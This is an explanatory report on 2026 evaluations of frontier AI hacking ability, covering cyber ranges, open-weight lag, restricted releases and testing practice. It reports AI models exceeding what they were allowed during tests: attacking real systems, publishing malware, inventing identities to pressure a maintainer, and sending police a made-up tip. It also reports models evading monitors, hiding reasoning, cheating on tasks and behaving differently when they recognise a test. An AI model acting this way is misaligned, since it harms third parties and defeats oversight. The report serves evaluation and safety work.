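An attacker needs no extra skill to use a larger token budget, because the model just keeps working, but does need more money. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. If the pattern continued, the model would need roughly 400 times as many tokens to get from step 16 to step 32, and one run would cost more than $30,000. Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds that far, and a model may be unable to do one of the later steps however many tokens it uses.

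Two months after Opus 4.6 came out, the first version of Mythos Preview averaged six more steps with the same number of tokens, so waiting for a better model was a much cheaper way to get further than buying more tokens. The budget still matters a great deal when testers compare a model with a threshold, because a model that fails within their limit may succeed for someone willing to spend ten times more. A failure is therefore informative only if the testers also state the limit.

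### Nobody to raise the alarm

Neither range had active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI had also designed "The Last Ones" to include a way to succeed. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

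The absence of defenders could make a large difference in a long attack. Suppose each of 32 steps carried only a 5% chance of alerting someone. The chance of getting through all of them unnoticed would be

0.95³² ≈ 19%

An alert doesn't always stop an attack, because staff may ignore it or respond too late. A careful attacker may also use quieter methods when there is a reason to, but these ranges don't penalise a model for being noisy, so its behaviour on them is a poor guide to how stealthy it could be. Many small organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, and the undefended ranges are more realistic for them than for a bank.

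### Zero Energy

AISI responded by building harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest, called Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The simulated network follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI did not plant a way in, so a model had to find a route the designers had not intended.

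AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off and no security team defending the network. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a foothold among the company's internal systems.

| Model | Completed runs in which it solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
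| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

A technical fault unrelated to the test cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The headline figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took about a third of the model's median time.

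Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it. A fairer comparison would give skilled human attackers the same network and starting point.

Because the safeguards were off, AISI measured what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra checks on people who want broader help with security work. AISI's result applies most to anyone who has the model without those limits, whether through permission, theft or a failure of the safeguards.

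The setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no login credentials. In effect, they started where an attacker would be after an initial break-in, so the test provides little evidence about whether they could get in from outside, which often depends on tricking an employee or finding an exposed machine. But models also start inside the network in "The Last Ones", so the error does not explain why AISI considered this result more impressive. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

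The lack of a security team is probably the most important limitation. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had automated security controls, but it had nobody to investigate warnings or disconnect machines. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given an attentive security team a long time to act. AISI did not measure whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause real damage.

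Another tester, Irregular, found less progress in evasion, the ability to avoid detection. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for the older model. It averaged 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85%, and 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%. If that pattern holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not part of the comparison, a test without defenders does not measure the skill that has improved least.

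Irregular's scores also help to explain how one model could fail Zero Energy every time and the next succeed every time. Individual skills had improved only modestly, but an attack needs many of them in succession, so small gains in reliability can make success much more likely. For example, a hypothetical model that gets each of 20 necessary steps right 94% of the time would complete all 20 in about 29% of attempts, while one that gets each right 99% of the time would do so in about 82%. The gap on Zero Energy was even larger, so the Astra models probably also did something that GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

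AISI's description of the models' methods supports this. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. In 2024 OpenAI had noticed that o1 sometimes kept to a plan that had failed. A model that can invent and test its own way into a system comes much closer to carrying out an adaptive cyberattack. AISI also considered the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for cybersecurity.

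Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, while AISI says the same model solved a hardened network every time. Both findings can be correct, because "hardened" has no agreed definition. Zero Energy was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways to break in. Irregular may have used targets that had fewer weaknesses or that required the model to stay hidden.

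A perfect score on one network also does not establish a success rate for others. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20, so its true rate on this network is very likely higher. But all 12 runs used the same machines with the same accidental weaknesses. On a different company's network, the model might fail every time, or it might succeed more quickly.

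AISI said readers should treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for the models' ability, since they solved everything they were given and nobody knows what would have stopped them. It is less clearly right for real attacks, because defenders could reduce the success rate below what AISI observed. The models had no internet access during the test, a sensible precaution given that agents in another AISI cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

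AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time it was used. The NCSC responded the same day, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that frontier AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations. An organisation with weaker defences than Zero Energy and nobody monitoring its network has good reason to worry even if the models would fail against a bank.

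### How far behind are open-weight models?

Nobody can restrict access to an open-weight model after its release, as OpenAI can with Astra. AISI therefore estimates how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of the best closed models. It compares an open-weight model with a closed model that had similar results and counts the months between their release dates.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The leading open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight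 model, trailed by five months on the narrow tasks and by more on the range.

AISI gave more weight to the narrow tasks because it had many of them but only a few ranges. The longer gap on the ranges may still be more relevant to autonomous attacks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. Better software around the model might help with planning but would do little to supply a missing skill, so the cause matters for predicting what comes next.

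When progress is fast, a gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, the leading model's horizon is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as that of a model 4 to 7 months behind.

Open-weight models partly make up for this by being cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times. Repeated runs would help if the model sometimes succeeded by luck, but not if it always got stuck at the same point.

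AISI presents the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. Four to seven months is short for an organisation that takes a year to replace old software. AISI did little to bring out the open-weight models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly shorter.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together before the planned weights release and published the results on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

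On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, the best in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3's average was close to the 16 steps Opus 4.6 reached with the same token limit, which suggests a gap of about five months and fits AISI's earlier estimate.

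The other main test was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit, with partial credit for reaching intermediate stages. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

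Kimi K3's score of 32% overstates how useful the model would be to an attacker, because the score includes partial credit. The model did not reach the last stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The leading models reached it for 20 of the 41 on average.

The two tests suggest different levels of danger. Chrome is among the most carefully defended programs in ordinary use, and few criminals could exploit a flaw in it themselves. "The Last Ones" is closer to the neglected networks that many criminals attack, and Kimi K3 could sometimes take over all of it without help. That one success in ten is more relevant to a small organisation with poor security than the 41 failures.

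Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. The American models would have refused many of these requests in public use, but the testers switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The comparison therefore shows that Kimi K3 was less capable, but not that it was safer to release. The assessment was preliminary, and the testers ran fewer evaluations than usual because of how the model was hosted.

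Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in October 2026 and published its weights in November. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, dated 8 December 2026, AISI reported that the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public, so AISI concluded that the time lag between closed and open-weight models had stayed broadly the same. However, Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model, and AISI compared the two models on only a few ranges.

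## 2026: danger ratings, restricted releases and accidents during cyber testing

Unlike Moonshot, which published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the developer of a closed model can decide after testing whether to release it to everyone, to selected users or to nobody. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had to make this decision about a model with exceptional hacking ability.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that only selected technology and cybersecurity companies would get Claude Mythos Preview, because it feared what others might do with the model. As its main evidence, Anthropic said the model had identified thousands of zero-days, many of them critical and some decades old, in widely used programs, according to News Trends' *Alarm as Unreleased AI Breaks Free During Safety Test*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

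That count came from Anthropic, and an attacker cannot use every flaw that a model finds. AISI's tests provided independent evidence of a different kind, with the model taking over a simulated company network in three of ten runs. If even a small share of the flaws were usable, a general release would have helped attackers find them before anyone had repaired them. Anthropic therefore gave the model to organisations that could repair the flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and presented the restriction as a stopgap while it developed stronger safeguards.

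According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), no AI company had handled a new model this way before. OpenAI came close in 2019, when it gave selected partners early access to the largest versions of GPT-2. But OpenAI had little evidence that its model was dangerous, whereas Anthropic had a list of flaws in real software.

Despite the restriction, unauthorised users had reached the model through an outside contractor by 20 April, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Limiting access to a few customers is still much safer than open access, but each customer's staff and suppliers are another possible way in.

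The restriction also did not cover what the model might do inside Anthropic. The company introduced a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before using it more widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites this as a reason to rely less on tests before release and more on gradual rollout, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

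By June OpenAI was also restricting a model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted security companies and researchers, and it updated the model to refuse fewer of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic later made a similar division, giving selected partners Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards and ordinary customers models with them, such as Claude Fable 5.

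### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI had been rating its models cautiously for some time. By December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach High, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Astra raised the question of whether a model could reach Critical, the level at which it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

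On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI cited three kinds of evidence, all from a version with fewer restrictions than ordinary users would get.

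| Evidence | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark: ExploitBench | 100% | The flaws are already known, and Astra may have seen them in training |
| Private benchmark: 20 serious flaws in the same browser component, disclosed more recently | Far more successful than GPT-5.6 Sol, using much less text; Astra also found and used two zero-days | Covers a single component |
| Expert-led assessment of a hardened browser and operating system | Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks | Few systems, and experts led the work |

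Only some of this evidence bears directly on the Critical threshold. Even a perfect score on ExploitBench does not show that the model can find flaws by itself. OpenAI built the private benchmark because it worried that the public one had leaked into Astra's training data. The two zero-days, a by-product of that test, were better evidence than the score.

"Cannot rule out" and "meets" require different kinds of proof. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, a model that completes a task has conclusively shown that it can do at least that much. A failure establishes much less. Suppose testers want to rule out that a model can break into 10% or more of well-defended systems. They would need 29 failures in a row on randomly chosen systems, because

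0.9²⁹ ≈ 5%

They would also have to be confident that they had brought out the model's best performance. Few developers could run such a test, so "cannot rule out" may become the usual verdict on strong models, even those below the threshold.

Saying that a model "meets" the threshold requires evidence of successes, which the expert assessment provided. That evidence fell slightly short of the threshold, which describes exploits of every severity in "many" critical systems. OpenAI's published examples concern browser software and an operating system, so the company had to extrapolate to other systems. This seems reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in common use, and if OpenAI was wrong, it erred on the side of caution.

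The rating had little practical effect because OpenAI had already imposed most of the stricter controls in August. In the same announcement, the company judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

### The safeguards OpenAI relied on

OpenAI said Astra could cause severe cyber harm if malicious people used it or if the model took harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

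To guard against malicious users, OpenAI withheld Astra's most advanced cyber abilities from the public. A small group of testers got them first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. For everyone else, OpenAI trained the model to refuse forbidden requests, used automated filters, investigated suspicious use afterwards, and set stricter limits on accounts it considered risky. In tests designed to elicit forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

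That is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If someone made ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

It would be more than 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and the other layers should catch some that get past the model. The release's safety therefore depends heavily on the filters and account checks, for which OpenAI gave no comparable figure in its announcement.

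To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI trained Astra to respect restrictions and added monitors that read its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but even zero attempts in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

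Two later findings make the case for release look weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. It could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. On 28 September, AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. That claim and AISI's finding could both be correct if Astra obeys explicit restrictions better than its predecessors but takes more unauthorised actions when no restriction is stated. In that case, OpenAI's tests of explicit restrictions would have missed the problem.

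### Should a Critical rating stop a release?

OpenAI released a model at the highest danger level it has defined. Its framework allowed this because the release decision depends on the safeguards.

There is a good argument for this decision. A model that helps only people repairing software reduces risk. Keeping a model private would not remove the danger, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. Withholding Astra would mostly have delayed wide access to such abilities rather than prevented it, because open-weight models have been trailing closed ones by only a few months.

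The opposing argument is that a threshold means little if a company can cross it and release the model two days later. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged its own safeguards and stood to profit from the release. Its standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but sets no numerical test that Astra could have failed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were staging releases, slowing some of them and pausing some training, "but neither is stopping".

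Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, moved work to more secure systems, and kept the strongest abilities from most users. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that the rating changed nothing. It is much more convincing as a complaint that outsiders cannot tell what result would have led OpenAI to say no.

Basing the release decision on safeguards also makes it depend on something harder to test than capability. Failed attacks can't prove that a model's safeguards will hold, however many there are, because the next attacker may be more skilled than the testers. OpenAI's evidence that Astra is capable is therefore stronger than its evidence that the public version is safe. Publishing a pass mark for the safeguards before the tests would not remove this problem, but it would make the release decision possible to check.

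### Models that attacked real systems during tests

OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face. But testers usually switch such safeguards off, so a model can be most dangerous during testing.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own transcripts. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It later found a fourth, from January, among transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

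All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside company. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that this had nothing to do with the exercise. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database.

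Anthropic at first described these incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it usually continued when the researchers reran its situation. Anthropic now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and pursued the task recklessly. If this is right, closing the internet connection would have prevented the damage but not corrected the behaviour.

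In AISI's accident, the network was configured as intended. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that testers had deliberately given the models internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. The testers ran seven models on two cyber ranges, in 122 runs. In ten of them, a model acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
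|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore acted outside its task in about 21% of its runs, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also belonged to a single sustained effort.

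In that effort, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI had set out to measure hacking and found that the model also attempted to manipulate a stranger. The persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 were not designed to detect this, because their participants had agreed to take part and the model could influence them only through the conversation.

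The test's design contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. AISI had not told the models to leave real people alone. But the behaviour also appeared in runs with correct instructions. The activity continued from 25 to 28 July, until AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

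On 9 October Anthropic disclosed milder cases, some from evaluations and some from ordinary work inside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around limits on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a made-up tip about a homicide. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. The cases still matter because some arose outside cyber testing, when nobody had asked the model to attack anything.

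In the July incidents, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models appeared to have goals of their own, and AISI likewise concluded that its agents had been trying to finish the task. These findings offer some reassurance about the models' motives, but the owner of a compromised system suffers the same damage whatever the model was trying to do.

### What testers changed

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all paused some of their work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed them one by one under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and held back its largest run until 28 August. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests.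 AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and had resumed most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Internet access became the exception in cyber testing, and AISI now requires its testers to justify it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to run cyber tests without internet access by default, confirm that every task has a solution within the rules, and tell the model which targets and actions are off limits. Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. OpenAI built offline environments for training and testing, and had its strongest models attack them. The headings of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier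 model training environment* list new routes to the internet among the models' findings, which is a good reason not to depend on isolation alone.

Testers also began watching models as they work, instead of reading samples of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI, staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

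When Anthropic tested its monitors on the earlier incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour. A different monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken claim to be in a simulation.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers go further and continue a frontier reinforcement learning run only if they have a structured, documented argument about its safety. OpenAI admits that such arguments cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

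### Realistic tests and contained tests

A realistic test gives the model what an attacker would have: internet access, plenty of time and no safeguards. Each of these makes an accident more likely or more harmful. Hacking tests also reward models for persisting and for finding unexpected ways round obstacles, and testers run them thousands of times. If each run had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious incident, the chance of at least one in 1,000 runs would be

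1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Containment reduces this danger but can make the results less informative. A model without internet access can't look up documentation or download tools, so its failure is weaker evidence that an attacker would fail with the same model. Telling the model what is off limits also makes a test safer, but an attacker would not give those instructions, and they can hide how the model behaves without them. AISI had not told Mythos 5 to avoid deceiving strangers, so it was able to learn that the model would deceive one.

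How much testers lose by isolating a test from the internet depends on what they want to measure. For finding and exploiting software flaws, the loss is probably small, because they can install a browser or an operating system on an isolated machine. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time without internet access. The loss is greater for attacks that depend on deceiving people. Simulated victims are a poor substitute, as Akbulut and colleagues found when they replaced their human participants with role-playing models, and real strangers have not agreed to take part. Testers could recruit volunteers to play the employees of an invented company, but volunteers who expect a trick may be harder to fool.

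AISI is trying to keep its tests somewhat realistic by controlling which parts of the internet a model can reach and watching what it does there. Anthropic will still consider internet access for outside tests of its unreleased models, provided Anthropic and the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its declared targets.

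## Why opaque models are hard to characterise

When a model fails a hacking test, the testers often can't tell whether it lacked the skill or only failed to show it. With an ordinary program, an engineer could investigate by reading the source code. A language model is opaque because its abilities lie in billions of numerical parameters, and nobody, including the company that trained it, can reliably work out from these what the model can do or why it acted as it did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, titled the first part of *An Alien Mind* (2026), his essay on such models, "Intellect we don't fully understand".

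### What ten failures can rule out

A failure is weaker evidence about ability than a success because it leaves several explanations open, of which bad luck is the simplest. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts at an attack. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

Testers who stop after ten attempts will therefore usually see no sign of the ability. Someone who makes 200 attempts will almost certainly see it, because the chance of at least one success is

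1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Those 200 attempts would cost $17,000, which many criminal groups could afford, based on AISI's price of $85 per attempt for a long run with Claude Opus 4.6.

Testers can also work backwards from their failures to the highest success rate *p* that remains believable. At 95% confidence, after *n* failures in a row, it is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still compatible with them |
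|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

AISI gave the first version of Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at "The Last Ones". If it had failed all ten, its true success rate could still have been about one in four. Kimi K3 could not run arbitrary code through any of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. If those 41 were a random sample of such flaws, the same formula implies that the model might still succeed with up to 7% of the wider group.

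These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real failures often share a cause. If a model fails because its instructions are poor, we learn little more from 3,000 failures than from ten about how it would do with better instructions. Failures on one set of tasks also don't rule out success on others.

In 2024 AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, which developers can use to show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. A convincing argument needs evidence that the model failed the test tasks, that the tasks are good stand-ins for real attacks, and that the testers brought out the model's best performance.

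### Bringing out a model's best performance

Elicitation can change a test result. A model that can only write text may describe an attack that it could carry out with a command line. A larger computing budget raises cyber scores, and AISI found that it also changes how fast the best models appear to be improving. Testers can also train the model further to make it refuse less often or to develop an ability that it shows only weakly.

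METR (2026) tested how well models follow instructions about what to include in their written reasoning, before and after further training. Training the models on one set of instructions raised their average score on a different test by 5.9%. The two sets had one very similar type of instruction, but the increase was still 5.0% when METR left it out, so most of the gain did not come from practising that type. Testers who had only prompted the original models would have recorded the lower score and could not have known how much a little training would raise it.

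Testers also have less time with a model than its later users. A pre-release assessment may last days or weeks, while users have months to improve the software around the model and share what works. Money also limits testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that soaring computing costs were straining evaluators' budgets just as models' capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

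An attacker may put in less effort than the assessors, so a thorough assessment can overstate what most attackers would achieve. But developers set thresholds for severe harm with the most capable misusers in mind, and for that purpose the model's best performance is the right thing to measure.

### What outside testers get to see

How much testers can elicit from a model depends on the access its developer gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds.

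| Access | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the system inputs and read its outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words |
| White-box | Examine all parameters and internal activity, and train the model further |
| Outside-the-box | Study how the developer built and uses the system, through its training data, code, documentation and internal test results |

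Most outside testers at the time had only black-box access to models, with limited documentation at most. Casper and colleagues compared this to judging a piece of software without reading or modifying its source code. Testers can't try every possible input, so their results depend on their guesses about which ones matter. They also can't study a model separately from the filters around it. If the system blocks a request for an exploit, the tester doesn't know whether the model could have written one.

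White-box access lets testers mount stronger attacks on the model's safeguards and train it further, which can reveal dormant abilities. Outside-the-box access lets them check other things, such as whether the solutions to a hacking puzzle were in the training data. Developers may fear that testers will leak the parameters, so Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which testers can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy it.

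A tester with white-box access has all of a model's parameters but still can't tell from them what the model can do. For assessing dangerous capabilities, the main benefit of this access is probably that the tester can train the model instead of only instructing it.

Access has improved since 2024, at least for some government testers. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with its cyber filters off (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026), which removes the difficulty of separating the model from its filters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often receive limited access to the model, little information about it and little time. The paper proposes three levels of access, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box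 access with comprehensive information, so that published results can state how closely the testers were able to examine the model. It rightly treats time separately, because a team with full access for two days may uncover fewer of a model's capabilities than a team with ordinary access for two months.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters more for tests of propensity than for tests of ability, because a model that recognises an honesty test can be honest until the test ends, but it still has to solve a hacking puzzle even if it knows the puzzle is a test.

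Test environments can reveal a lot about who is running the test. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent in an ordinary test might not look for such clues.

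Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is a separate question. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations during real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise one.

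The researchers then changed what they told the models. Telling them that the task was an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling them what it was meant to measure had a large effect. Naming the correct objective moved the results in the opposite direction from naming an incorrect one. The gap between tests and real use was also widest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the objective. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may continue despite a warning that it would otherwise have obeyed.

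*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment that produced a more familiar pattern. The experiment gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
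| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheats 87% less often than the older one on the labelled task, but 40% less often on the unlabelled task. A developer who used only obvious tests would therefore greatly overestimate its progress. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice called the results very tentative.

peralice's line affected Fable 5.2, whereas Hsu and Arnesen found that merely mentioning an evaluation changes little. The difference may be that peralice's line also mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about the objective. Both results are consistent with models responding to what they infer a test measures.

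In both studies, the researchers induced the changes in behaviour by adding information, but nobody told the models to cheat or to ignore warnings. Models can also make the opposite mistake. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, Claude models attacked real systems while describing their surroundings as a simulation.

### Deliberate underperformance

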